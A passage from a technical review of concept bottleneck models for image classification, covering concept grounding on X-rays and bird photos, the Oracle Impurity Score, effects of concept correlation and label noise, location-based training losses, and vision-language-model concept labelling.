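Furby and colleagues then tried real images from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Their concepts were 13 observations, such as "fracture" and "support devices" (a pacemaker, for instance), and the label was "no findings". The training labels are instance-level, but a program extracted them from radiology reports, and the researchers counted its uncertain cases as present. The data therefore don't fully meet their first condition. Average concept accuracy was about 75%.

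The class-level versions used for comparison were made from the most common combinations of three, four and five findings. Models trained on these versions produced nearly the same saliency map for every finding in an X-ray, while the instance-level models produced clearly different maps for different findings.

Different maps can still be wrong, so the researchers compared them with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around the findings. In one X-ray, the maps for "atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) mostly fell inside the outlines. The map for an enlarged heart covered part of the outlined area, and the map for "support devices" missed the outlined devices. On average, even the best concept had just under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outline.

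That figure isn't comparable with the 70–80% for cards. It counts relevance anywhere in the image, and the score expected by chance depends on the size of the outlined area. An uninformative map would put a third of its relevance inside an outline that covers a third of the X-ray.

Two other results weaken the case. For cards, Furby and colleagues considered a concept grounded if the right card had high positive and low negative relevance, but on the X-rays the shares of positive and negative relevance were almost the same. For some concepts, including "lung opacity", the class-level models also had a larger share of relevance inside the outline than the instance-level models. The researchers' explanation is that a model that uses one area for every concept will be right for whichever concept belongs there. This is plausible, but it means that a high share for a single concept can't show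 that the instance-level models are grounded either.

The class-level versions were also much smaller, with between 636 and 44,974 images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The X-ray results support the claim that a model can't separate findings that are always paired in its training data, but they don't show that instance-level labels lead to grounded concepts on medical images.

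### What the Oracle Impurity Score measures

The card study also reports the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which is easily mistaken for a measure of grounding. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced OIS to measure whether a concept score predicts other concepts better or worse than the true labels do.

The calculation uses small helper networks. One helper receives the model's score for concept i and predicts whether concept j is present. Another does the same from the true label of concept i. The quality of each prediction is its AUC, the probability that a random image with concept j gets a higher output than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If P_ij is the AUC from the model's score, O_ij is the AUC from the true label, and there are k concepts, then:

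OIS = (2/k) × √(sum over all i and j of (P_ij − O_ij)²)

Suppose two concepts are independent, so the true label of one doesn't help predict the other and O₁₂ = O₂₁ = 0.5. If each score predicts its own concept perfectly but also predicts the other with an AUC of 0.7, then OIS = √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. An OIS of 0 means the model's scores are exactly as informative about every concept as the true labels, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

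| Training data | OIS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Poker cards | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random cards | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Class-level poker cards | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The typical (root-mean-square) gap between P and O is half the OIS, or about 0.10 for the first two versions and 0.13 for the last. The OIS ranks the versions in the same order as the saliency results, with the worst-grounded models scoring worst. But the formula uses only scores and labels, not pixels, so the species lookup table would get a perfect 0.

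In the class-level card models, the score for the Four of Clubs could accurately predict the Six and Nine of Diamonds, which never appear with it. Furby and colleagues attribute this to the extra information that a score between 0 and 1 can carry. The concept was therefore impure, but the model still appeared to read it from the right place, since it was one of the two concepts whose relevance fell on the right card.

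The score can also penalise a model for ignoring the other cards, even though ignoring them is good for grounding. The researchers tested both the random-card and poker-card models on poker cards, where some cards predict others. They suggest that the random-card models scored slightly worse because they hadn't learned those correlations.

In experiments by Raman and colleagues, the OIS was also one of the two measures that barely changed with network depth, staying between 0.05 and 0.10. The card example is more convincing, given the doubts about locality leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the OIS to measure concept leakage, which is a better use for it.

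### How much correlation is too much?

The card experiments compare random hands with completely fixed ones, but real datasets lie in between. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) varied the correlation gradually. They generated images containing two to four of six solid shapes and controlled how often a torus (a ring) appeared with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They then tested the models on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Each full dataset had 10,000 images whatever the correlation, unlike in Raman and colleagues' sweep of concept combinations.

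The torus was easy to learn at any correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere didn't drop until the correlation reached about 0.9. If each shape appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that only 5% of images contain one of the two shapes without the other. A few hundred such images were evidently enough for the network to learn to tell the shapes apart. With less training data, accuracy began to fall at lower correlations.

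When the correlation was exactly 1, there were no exceptions to learn from:

| Shapes that always occurred together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |

The "icosphere" score was probably detecting the torus, since that would produce almost exactly the 43–44% accuracy that Heidemann and colleagues measured. In an uncorrelated image with three of the six shapes, the torus and icosphere are both present in 4 of the 20 possible combinations and both absent in another 4, so a score that copies the torus is right 40% of the time. With two or four shapes, it is right in 7 of 15 combinations, or 47%. If images with two, three and four shapes are equally common, the average is 44%.

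The model in the red-wing example relied equally on two cues, but these networks often relied only on the easier shape. Here too, a test set with the same correlations as the training data didn't reveal the fault.

These results support Furby and colleagues' claim that data can solve the problem. They also show that the requirements on the data are less strict, since concepts can be strongly correlated as long as there are enough exceptions.

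### From generated images to photographs

Photographs of birds may not meet this weaker condition, even though most pairs of concepts in CUB are only weakly correlated. Of the 5,095 pairs that Heidemann and colleagues examined, 4,011 had a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, and only 119 were above 0.6. With class-level labels, a network can still predict a concept by recognising the species from a combination of features, none of which is strongly correlated with that concept. Checking pairs of concepts for correlation therefore won't tell you whether a dataset allows this shortcut.

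Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on images where both concepts in a pair were present or both were absent with accuracy on images where only one was present. As expected, accuracy was clearly lower on the second group for pairs with correlations near 1. They also edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and the scores for several bill concepts stayed high, two of them even without the head.

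In their example from German traffic signs, the concepts "number 1" and "number 2" had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 from a sign barely changed either score, while removing the 2 changed both, even though the accuracy comparison had suggested that "number 2" was the less well-learned concept. The researchers suspect the cause is more complex correlations than those between pairs of concepts. They also note that the scores without the 2 varied greatly between training runs, so in some models neither number may have mattered.

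A larger test comes from *SUB* (2025), a benchmark of generated bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The CBMs tested had concept accuracies of up to 96.7% on CUB, but the best of them detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time. Human annotators detected it 94.0% of the time, so the images weren't especially ambiguous. The models' low detection rate is what one would expect if they had learned the usual combinations of attributes instead of the individual attributes. This supports Furby and colleagues' explanation but not yet their solution, because the models were trained on CUB's usual combinations rather than more varied ones.

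### Two kinds of wrong label

The other condition is that labels match what is visible. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of mismatched labels by randomly flipping CUB's concept labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4%, and with 40% flipped it fell to 4.0%. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4% at 40% noise. Most of that drop was in about 23% of the concepts, which averaged 39.6% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for the rest.

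Park and colleagues recovered a little of this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes don't increase the loss much. It raised the 39.6% to 43.7%. They measured accuracy, interventions and how well the model's internal features matched the concepts, but not where in the image the scores came from.

Random flips are also the wrong kind of error for testing the argument by Furby and colleagues. No part of the image predicts a random flip, so the flips make learning harder without favouring one part of the bird over another. But when a crow is labelled "black tail" and its tail is out of the frame, the rest of the crow predicts the label very well, so training rewards a model for inferring the tail's colour from the head. An error like this can leave measured accuracy high while making grounding worse.

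Better annotation doesn't remove all such errors, because ordinary training creates new ones. Developers usually crop training images at random, and Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that a crop can hide a concept while its label stays the same. For example, a correct label for a tail becomes wrong if the crop cuts the tail off.

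Their remedy changes the loss instead of the labels. During training, the model samples concept values from its own predictions, and the loss treats the given labels only as preferable to that sample. If the two agree, there is no update. On average, this multiplies the usual update by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the label. Penaloza and colleagues report better performance than with cross-entropy on three real-world datasets, with and without added noise.

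This probably wouldn't help much with the cropped tail. Suppose a grounded model gives "black tail" a probability of 0.1 because the tail is out of the frame. Cross-entropy pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p = 0.9, and the new loss pushes it up with an average strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training would still strongly push the model to find evidence for the tail somewhere else.

Wrong labels also occur outside bird datasets. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes tests on Broden, a widely used dataset of images labelled by concept. When an image model seemed unable to represent certain concepts, the researchers looked at the images and found that the labels were wrong.

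### Repairing the data

One fix is to label fewer images more carefully. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a procedure that annotates up to 1,000 images per concept and spreads the examples across classes, so that a concept doesn't become a stand-in for a class. The concept loss skips every image–concept pair without an annotation, so the model isn't pushed toward a yes or no that nobody has checked.

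CUB already contains some of the information needed for a similar repair. Saralajew and colleagues describe how the original annotations include a certainty score from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the worker couldn't observe the attribute. Training could skip those entries, so that the model isn't trained to predict the attributes of a tail hidden in the photo. But spreading examples across species can't separate a concept from a species if every bird of that species has it.

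Another repair leaves the labels alone and gives more weight to the informative images. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on images that contained only one of two correlated shapes:

| Shape tested and its partner | Correlation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
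| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

The gains are real but incomplete, and each dataset had only one pair of correlated concepts. In a dataset with hundreds of such pairs, one photograph could be an exception for one pair and typical for another, so it isn't obvious what weight it should get. Weighting exceptions also can't help when two concepts always occur together, because there are no exceptions.

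They also trained a separate network for each concept, which mainly helped shapes outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, for example, accuracy for the cylinder had fallen to 77.2%, and separate networks raised it by 21.1 points. Accuracy for the cube itself rose by only 0.1 points, because there was still no training image that showed a torus without a cube.

Removing correlations can also make interventions less effective. In experiments with coloured digits, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that interventions became more effective as the correlation between concepts increased. If colour predicts the digit, correcting one concept also provides information about the other. Furby and colleagues allow for this by advising against correlations only when they are unintended, but a label doesn't indicate to the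 network which correlations its developers intended.

For real datasets, Heidemann and colleagues suggest generating images in which concepts vary independently. They also suggest giving the model a concept's location in a few of the training images, which goes beyond better yes/no labels.

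## The case for training losses that say where to look

Heidemann and colleagues' suggestion of marking a concept's location in a few training images follows from a simple argument. A yes/no label for "red wing" doesn't indicate where the wing is, and developers can't always collect more varied data, because nobody can photograph a species that doesn't exist. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, point out that k yes/no attributes allow up to 2^k combinations, and training data may contain only a fraction of the plausible ones. Developers who know that the evidence should come from the wing can put that knowledge into the loss instead:

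total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss + μ × location loss

For each concept in each image, the location loss usually compares a map of where the concept's score comes from with a mask that marks the concept's region. The weight μ sets how much this loss counts. Training can skip the loss for images without a mask.

### One map, three penalties

Divide a photograph into nine squares, with the bird's crown in the top middle square and its wing in two squares of the middle row. Suppose a saliency method gives this map for "red wing":

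| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.4 (crown) | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.3 (wing) | 0.2 (wing) |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest penalty adds up the squared saliency outside the mask, which gives 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. With μ = 1, this penalty is larger than the concept loss of 0.105 for a correct score of 0.90.

The Dice loss measures how poorly the map and the mask overlap. The saliency sums to 0.5 inside the mask and 1.0 over the whole map, and the mask covers 2 squares, so the loss is 1 − 2 × 0.5/(1.0 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

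A loss can also compare only the centres of the map and the mask. The average position of the saliency is row 1.5, column 2.1, and the centre of the wing is row 2, column 2.5, so the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. Ramachandram guides attention with a loss that measures a similar distance.

The three penalties reward different things:

| Map for "red wing" | Squared saliency outside | Dice loss | Squared distance between centres |
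|---|---|---|---|
| The map above | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| The crown's 0.4 moved to the middle wing square | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 on the crown, 0.5 in the bottom right square | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

The distance between centres can be zero even if the map misses the wing completely, as in the third row. The penalty on outside saliency is zero for a blank map, so only the concept loss stops the model from ignoring the picture.

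### Penalising gradients in the wrong place

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the plain gradient as the map. Someone marks the pixels that shouldn't matter in an image, and training penalises the gradient there:

location loss = sum over images and marked pixels d of (∂/∂x_d of the sum over classes k of ln p_k)²

Here x_d is the value of pixel d and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Even relevant pixels should often have small gradients when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

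This penalty breaks the tie between the three "red wing" predictors p = σ(a·w + b·h) from the earlier example, where the wing and crown always matched. Suppose the crown is marked as irrelevant. The sum of the log probabilities is ln p + ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the crown h is b(1 − 2p). All three predictors gave p = 0.90 or 0.10, so the penalty on each photograph, the square of this slope, is about 0.64b². The penalty is 0 for the predictor that uses the wing, 0.78 for the one that uses both and 3.1 for the one that uses the crown. The concept loss is still 0.105 for all three, so the predictor that uses the wing now has the lowest total loss.

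Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on normal digits.

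Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the penalty's weight, because the validation images usually contain the same misleading cue as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising the weight until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss, and found that a weight that was off by a factor of ten made little difference.

They also found that a few masks can be enough. In another experiment, two rules predicted the class of a tiny coloured image equally well, one based on the corners and one on the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising its use of the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, made it switch to the top-row rule, and 50 images were enough if every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties, the network used a mixture of both rules.

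These experiments used class labels, but the same formula works for a concept score if each concept has its own mask. Training would be slower, since a model with 112 concepts needs 112 separate gradients for each image.

### When the wrong cue is in the right place

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, extended the idea to models with named concepts. Their loss has a visual term, which corrects where the model looks, and a concept-level term, which corrects how the model uses concepts to predict the label. They tested only the concept-level term in their concept model, because they assumed its concept predictor already looked in the right places. They tested the visual term on an ordinary image network.

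The images were computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In one dataset, a class consisted of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in its training images was grey. Stammer and colleagues trained the network to match its saliency maps to the outlines of the relevant objects. The maps improved, but accuracy on test scenes with cubes of any colour rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The correction helped more on a larger dataset with seven classes, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3%.

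No mask can separate the colour grey from the cube, because they occupy the same pixels. The concept-level term can separate them, for example by penalising any use of "grey". With the true class rules as feedback, this term raised the concept model's accuracy on the first dataset from 81.7% to 91.3%. In a CBM, a location loss can therefore stop "red wing" from depending on the crown, but not from depending on the wing's shape or pattern.

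### Which attributes should share features

Jayaraman and colleagues had tried to separate attributes without masks, six years before Koh and colleagues revived CBMs. They sorted CUB's 312 attributes into the dataset's 28 groups, such as belly colour and beak shape, and trained a linear classifier for each attribute. Attributes in the same group were supposed to rely on the same image features, and attributes in different groups on different ones. If w_dm is the weight of feature d in the classifier for attribute m, the penalty is:

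penalty = sum over features d and groups of √(sum of w_dm² over the attributes m in the group)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 for one attribute and 4 for another. If the attributes are in the same group, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If they are in different groups, it is 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty is therefore lower when attributes in the same group use the same features.

In Jayaraman and colleagues' method, the penalty and the classification loss are both sums of separate terms for each group. For a given strength of penalty, the best weights for the wing colours are therefore the same whichever features the crown attributes use. The formula doesn't make the groups compete for features, although the paper describes them as competing.

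Any benefit is better explained by evidence being pooled across the attributes in a group. The crown may predict "red wing" in the training images, but it is unlikely to predict "brown wing" and "yellow wing" just as well, whereas features of the wing help predict all three.

They trained on half of the species and tested on the other half, where attributes occur in different combinations. Mean average precision, which measures how well the classifiers rank images that have an attribute above those that don't, was 0.211, compared with 0.184 for ordinary classifiers. On two other datasets, the method did better than ordinary classifiers on new kinds of object but worse on familiar ones, as one would expect if the ordinary classifiers relied on correlations that held only for the familiar objects.

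In one example, the ordinary classifier for "brown wing" relied on the bird's head, while the new one relied almost entirely on the wing. Each feature came from an annotated body part and the classifiers were linear, so the weights show directly which parts they used, without a saliency method. In deep networks, by contrast, features can mix information from many parts of the image, so two concepts could use different features that both depend on the head.

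### Outlines of skin lesions

Masks are easier to justify in medicine, where a doctor may already have outlined the relevant area. *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2023) uses eight concepts that dermatologists look for, such as "irregular streaks" and "blue-whitish veil". Its network produces one map per concept and averages each map to get that concept's score. A modified Dice loss trains the maps to overlap with the lesion.

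The masks came from a segmentation model trained on a separate set of outlined lesions. They cover the whole lesion, so the loss can teach the network to ignore healthy skin, but not to find the streaks within the lesion.

In the published examples, the maps concentrated on the lesion only when Patrício and colleagues used this loss and also deleted everything outside the lesion before giving the image to the network. The deleted pixels can't affect the score, although the shape of the outline still can.

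The loss barely affected diagnostic accuracy. On a combined dataset of 1,027 images, adding it to the label loss changed accuracy from 86.0% to 85.5%, with similar variation between runs.

Patrício and colleagues also compared three versions of the model, each built on a different network. Their maps for the same concept overlapped well, with Dice coefficients between 0.78 and 0.91, which Patrício and colleagues take as evidence that the locations are meaningful. But all three networks were trained to match the same lesion outlines, so their maps would probably overlap even if none had found the streaks.

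### Checking the peak against the bird

Huang and colleagues measured location more systematically, using CUB's annotated body parts. They cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to a standard size. For each concept present in an image, they found the peak of its map, drew a box 90 pixels wide around it and checked whether the annotated part lay inside. Their concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of images in which the part lay inside the box, averaged over concepts. This is a form of pointing accuracy, the share of cases in which a model's strongest response falls close to the right part.

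If the crops are 224 pixels wide, a common size for such networks, the box covers 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would fall inside it at most 16% of the time.

They tested four existing kinds of CBM and their own, each on eight backbones, the pretrained networks that turn an image into features. Five backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, which use attention to combine information from across the image. Averaging the published scores gives:

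| Model | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 22.7 | 12.6 |
| Hard CBM (passes on only yes/no concept values) | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Label-free CBM | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM (converts an already trained network) | 39.6 | 13.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' network without location losses | 45.2 | 33.1 |
| … with cross-layer alignment | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| … and prediction alignment | 63.0 | 42.2 |
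| … and cross-image alignment | 67.3 | 45.3 |

The standard CBM scored between 11.7 and 26.2 depending on the backbone, not far from what random peaks would achieve.

Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which averages an ordinary network's features over the whole image before the network predicts concepts. Their network instead learns 2,000 prototypes, feature patterns that should each represent a body part. It compares every prototype with every position in the feature map, keeps each prototype's best match, and predicts the concepts from a weighted sum of these matches. A concept's map is the average of the maps of its ten most important prototypes.

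They then add three losses, none of which needs annotated locations:

- **Cross-layer alignment** tries to keep the last feature map lined up with the image. If two positions have similar features in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels, they should have similar features in the last layer.
- **Cross-image alignment** flips or rotates the image and penalises the network if its features don't flip or rotate in the same way.
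- **Prediction alignment** sorts concepts into ten groups by body part. It pulls together the centres of the maps for concepts in the same group and pushes apart the centres for different groups.

Prediction alignment added the most, about 10 of the 18 points that the three losses added on average. It trains the network to read "black forehead" and "grey forehead" from the same place, but doesn't specify which place. The loss would be the same if the network read all wing concepts from the tail and all tail concepts from the wing, so the network still has to learn the right part from the concept loss. Prediction alignment also rewards any extra distance between groups, even for neighbouring parts such as the forehead and the crown.

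The full model scored 40.2 points higher than the standard CBM. About 22 of those points came from the prototype network, so the result supports changing the architecture at least as much as changing the loss. Average species accuracy also rose from 79.3% to 81.5%, and nearly all of that gain came from the prototype network.

The comparison with older CBMs isn't quite fair. Huang and colleagues used the new model's own maps but had to use Grad-CAM++, a saliency method for convolutional networks, for the others. This could partly explain the low transformer scores. The 18-point gain from the losses comes from a cleaner comparison, since both versions use prototype maps. But prediction alignment directly trains the positions of these maps, so a higher score doesn't prove that the concept predictions depend on the right parts.

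A masking test provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant body part and measured concept accuracy in models trained with and without the three losses. The models were about equally accurate on intact photographs, but hiding the part reduced accuracy much more in the model trained with the losses. This suggests that the losses changed what the model used as well as the regions its maps highlighted.

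### A correct map and the same computation

The main objection to location losses is that they train the explanation, and a network may be able to change its explanation without changing how it computes the score. In Huang and colleagues' model, prediction alignment moves the maps of a concept's ten most important prototypes, but the score can depend on all 2,000. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that a position in a deep feature map may not match the same position in the image, so such losses encourage a model to use local evidence but can't guarantee it.

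The problem is easiest to see when the model doesn't use the map to calculate its prediction. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) describes a defect detector, not a concept model, that uses masks to guide the average of all the channels in the network's last convolutional layer. Suppose one channel has the value +1 at an irrelevant spot and another has −1. The average is 0, so the map is blank there. But if the next layer keeps only positive values, the +1 still affects the prediction.

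Gradient penalties have a similar weakness. A "red wing" predictor could ignore the wing and output 0.90 whenever the crown value h is above 0.5 and 0.10 whenever it is below −0.5. In every training photograph h is either 1 or −1, so small changes in h don't affect the output. The gradient and the penalty are therefore zero, but the predictor still outputs 0.10 for the test bird with a red wing and a brown crown.

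In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two input features, one of which it was supposed to ignore. With a gradient penalty, the network was insensitive to that feature at the training points but still used it elsewhere. Strong weight decay fixed the problem by making the function smoother, but smoothing the whole model can reduce its accuracy. They also proved a version of the result for Gaussian processes, statistical models that are easier to analyse than neural networks.

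The proposed remedy is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the model to still give the right answer. If training changes the crown from 1 to −1 in a red-winged bird, the loss of the crown-based predictor rises from 0.105 to 2.3. The changes have to be large enough, though, because changing the crown value h by at most 0.4 would never reveal that this predictor relies on the crown.

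Training a model to ignore changes to irrelevant features works poorly when there are many of them, as in a photograph. Heo and colleagues give an example with D irrelevant features that each give the answer exactly and one relevant feature that gives it with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the irrelevant features, their combined weight is D/(D + K). With D = 90 and K = 10, the irrelevant features still have 90% of the weight, because random changes to 90 features largely cancel out. Searching for the most harmful change instead of using a random one helps, but the search gets harder as the number of features grows.

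Heo and colleagues therefore combine perturbations with the gradient penalty, and report 20–90% fewer errors than the best earlier method. They tested this on class labels with known misleading cues, such as coloured patches in photographs of skin, so we don't yet know how well the combined method would work for a hundred concepts, each with its own mask.

Someone also has to supply those masks. Heo and colleagues concede that drawing them by hand can be impractical, although software can find a cue that looks the same in every image, and other models can now propose boxes or masks for named objects. Some concepts are difficult for anyone to outline, even when they are easy to see. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of "pointiness" in a shoe.

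## Concept locations supplied by vision-language models

Besides drawing masks, annotators have to decide which concepts are present in each image. For CUB, crowdworkers made about 3.7 million yes/no judgements. ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, would need about 6 billion judgements for the 4,741 concepts that one recent CBM uses. Researchers have therefore turned to models trained on pictures and text, first for concept labels and later for concept locations.

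### Labels from image–text similarity

Most of this work uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector I and a phrase into a vector T, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = I·T / (|I| × |T|)

The label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these scores in place of human labels. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) describes how the concepts are chosen. A language model lists features that help to recognise each class, things usually seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. A filter then drops entries that are too long, too similar to a class name or another entry, or absent from the training images.

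CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept. Training fits a linear layer on top of an existing backbone so that each concept's scores follow the same pattern across the images as CLIP's scores. The loss centres both lists of scores on zero and cubes them before comparing them, so strong matches dominate the comparison. For example, a score of 2 becomes 8, while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.125. A second linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, predicts the label.

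Post-hoc CBMs also add a concept layer to an already trained backbone. Some learn the concepts from a separate labelled dataset such as Broden, and others use CLIP's text vectors.

Neither approach needs human labels for the task's own images, but language models also generate concepts that no photograph can show. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives "loud music" and "location" as examples from a label-free CBM.

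### One score for the whole photograph

CLIP's similarity score can't show where a concept is, because CLIP condenses the whole photograph into one vector before computing the score. A red flower in the background could therefore raise the score for "red wing".

The CBM trained on these scores has the same problem. Such models usually use average pooling followed by a linear layer, so a concept's score is the average of its scores at the individual positions. Suppose the target for "red wing" is 0.3 and the image has four positions. The average is 0.3, and the loss is the same, whether the score is 1.2 at the wing and 0 elsewhere, 1.2 at the crown and 0 elsewhere, or 0.3 at every position.

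This is consistent with the masking results of Raman and colleagues, who found that hiding the part of a bird a concept refers to changed label-free concept scores no more than hiding a different part.

### Boxes that turn into yes/no labels

Srivastava and colleagues replace the similarity scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a photograph and a phrase and returns boxes around whatever matches the phrase, each with a confidence value. Their model, VLG-CBM, gets its labels in three steps:

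1. A language model proposes concepts for each class.
2. For each training photograph, the detector looks for the concepts proposed for that photograph's class. Boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less are discarded.
3. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes remains. Concepts without a box in any photograph are dropped, which removes most of the "loud music" kind.

VLG-CBM uses the boxes mainly to decide which yes/no labels each image gets. The concept loss is the usual cross-entropy on these labels, so it doesn't include the box coordinates. The coordinates matter only in an extra step that crops some training images to a randomly chosen box and changes the target to that box's concept. A crop of the wing forces the network to recognise "red wing" from the wing alone, but in a full photograph the network can still use the crown.

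The second step also ties the labels to the species. If the language model didn't list "red wing" for crows, no crow can get that label, whatever the photograph shows. If the detector found every listed concept in every photograph, all photographs of a species would have the same labels, like CUB's class-level labels.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's own concept labels:

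| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

Recall is the share of concepts labelled present in CUB that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct. At every threshold, more than a quarter of the detections were wrong. A stricter threshold lost correct detections without improving precision, so the detector's confidence was little help in telling correct detections from wrong ones. The very high recall may also partly reflect errors. If the comparison used CUB's class-level labels, it counted tails as present even when they were hidden, and a detector could reach 99% only by reporting many of these hidden tails.

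VLG-CBM classified 75.8% of CUB photographs correctly using about five concepts per species, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On Waterbirds, which pastes CUB's birds onto other backgrounds, the accuracy of both models fell to 69.8%. The concept layer didn't make the model more dependent on backgrounds, but the boxes gave it no clear advantage over the original network.

Ramachandram notes that DCBM (Prasse et al., 2025) takes its regions from a segmentation model instead of using boxes. A segmented region can follow the outline of a wing and leave out the branch behind it. But this restricts what the network reads only if the network receives only the pixels inside the outline or a loss penalises using pixels outside it.

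### A map for each concept

To train their model, SALF-CBM, Benou and Riklin Raviv draw a red circle on the photograph at each of 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid, one at a time, and compute CLIP's similarity between each marked photograph and every concept. Earlier work had found that such a circle makes CLIP's score reflect mainly what is inside it. The scores give the network a 7 × 7 map of targets for each concept.

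The concept layer then predicts these maps. It applies the same linear function to the backbone's features at each position, without averaging them first. For concept m and position (h, w), let q be the list of predicted scores over all training images and p the list of CLIP's scores. The loss is:

loss = −(sum over m, h and w of sim(q, p))

Here sim is the cubed similarity that label-free CBMs use. The model then pools each map into one concept score, and a sparse linear layer predicts the label from these scores.

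The map is therefore part of the calculation, whereas Grad-CAM and similar methods produce theirs afterwards. But if the pooling is a simple average, applying the linear function at every position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the features and applying the function once. In that case, an ordinary label-free CBM with the same weights could produce SALF-CBM's final scores. The targets for each position influence the learned weights, but the network can still use information from the whole photograph.

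The features at one position can also depend on a large part of the image, and training leaves the backbone unchanged. CLIP's targets have a similar limitation because CLIP also receives the part of the photograph outside the circle. If the circle surrounds a branch that hides the tail, CLIP's score for "black tail" could still reflect the species.

With sparse final layers, SALF-CBM reached 74.4% accuracy on CUB, and the label-free CBM reached 74.3%. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where SALF-CBM reached 75.3% and the label-free CBM reached 72.0%. SALF-CBM also did slightly better on ImageNet than the original backbone with a sparse final layer, which reached 74.4%.

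Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which the main object is outlined. SALF-CBM's maps assigned 76.9% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six saliency methods, although one of the six had a higher average precision. The concepts in this test were whole classes, such as "an image of a goose". The test therefore shows that the maps can locate a goose, but not whether the map for "orange beak" locates the beak.

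Users can also edit a map in one region. In one example, the model classified a traffic light as a parking meter. The researchers raised the values of two concepts, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", over the lights, and the model then predicted the correct class. With average pooling, however, where the edit is made does not affect the label. Adding 1 to five of the 49 positions raises the concept's score by 5/49, whether those positions show the lights or the sky.

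### Matching patches to concepts

*Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOT-CBM, a model in which concepts compete for parts of the image. The model divides each image into 324 patches. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, provides a feature vector for each patch, and CLIP's text encoder provides one for each concept. Small trainable networks adapt both sets of vectors. The cost d_ij of matching patch i to concept j is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

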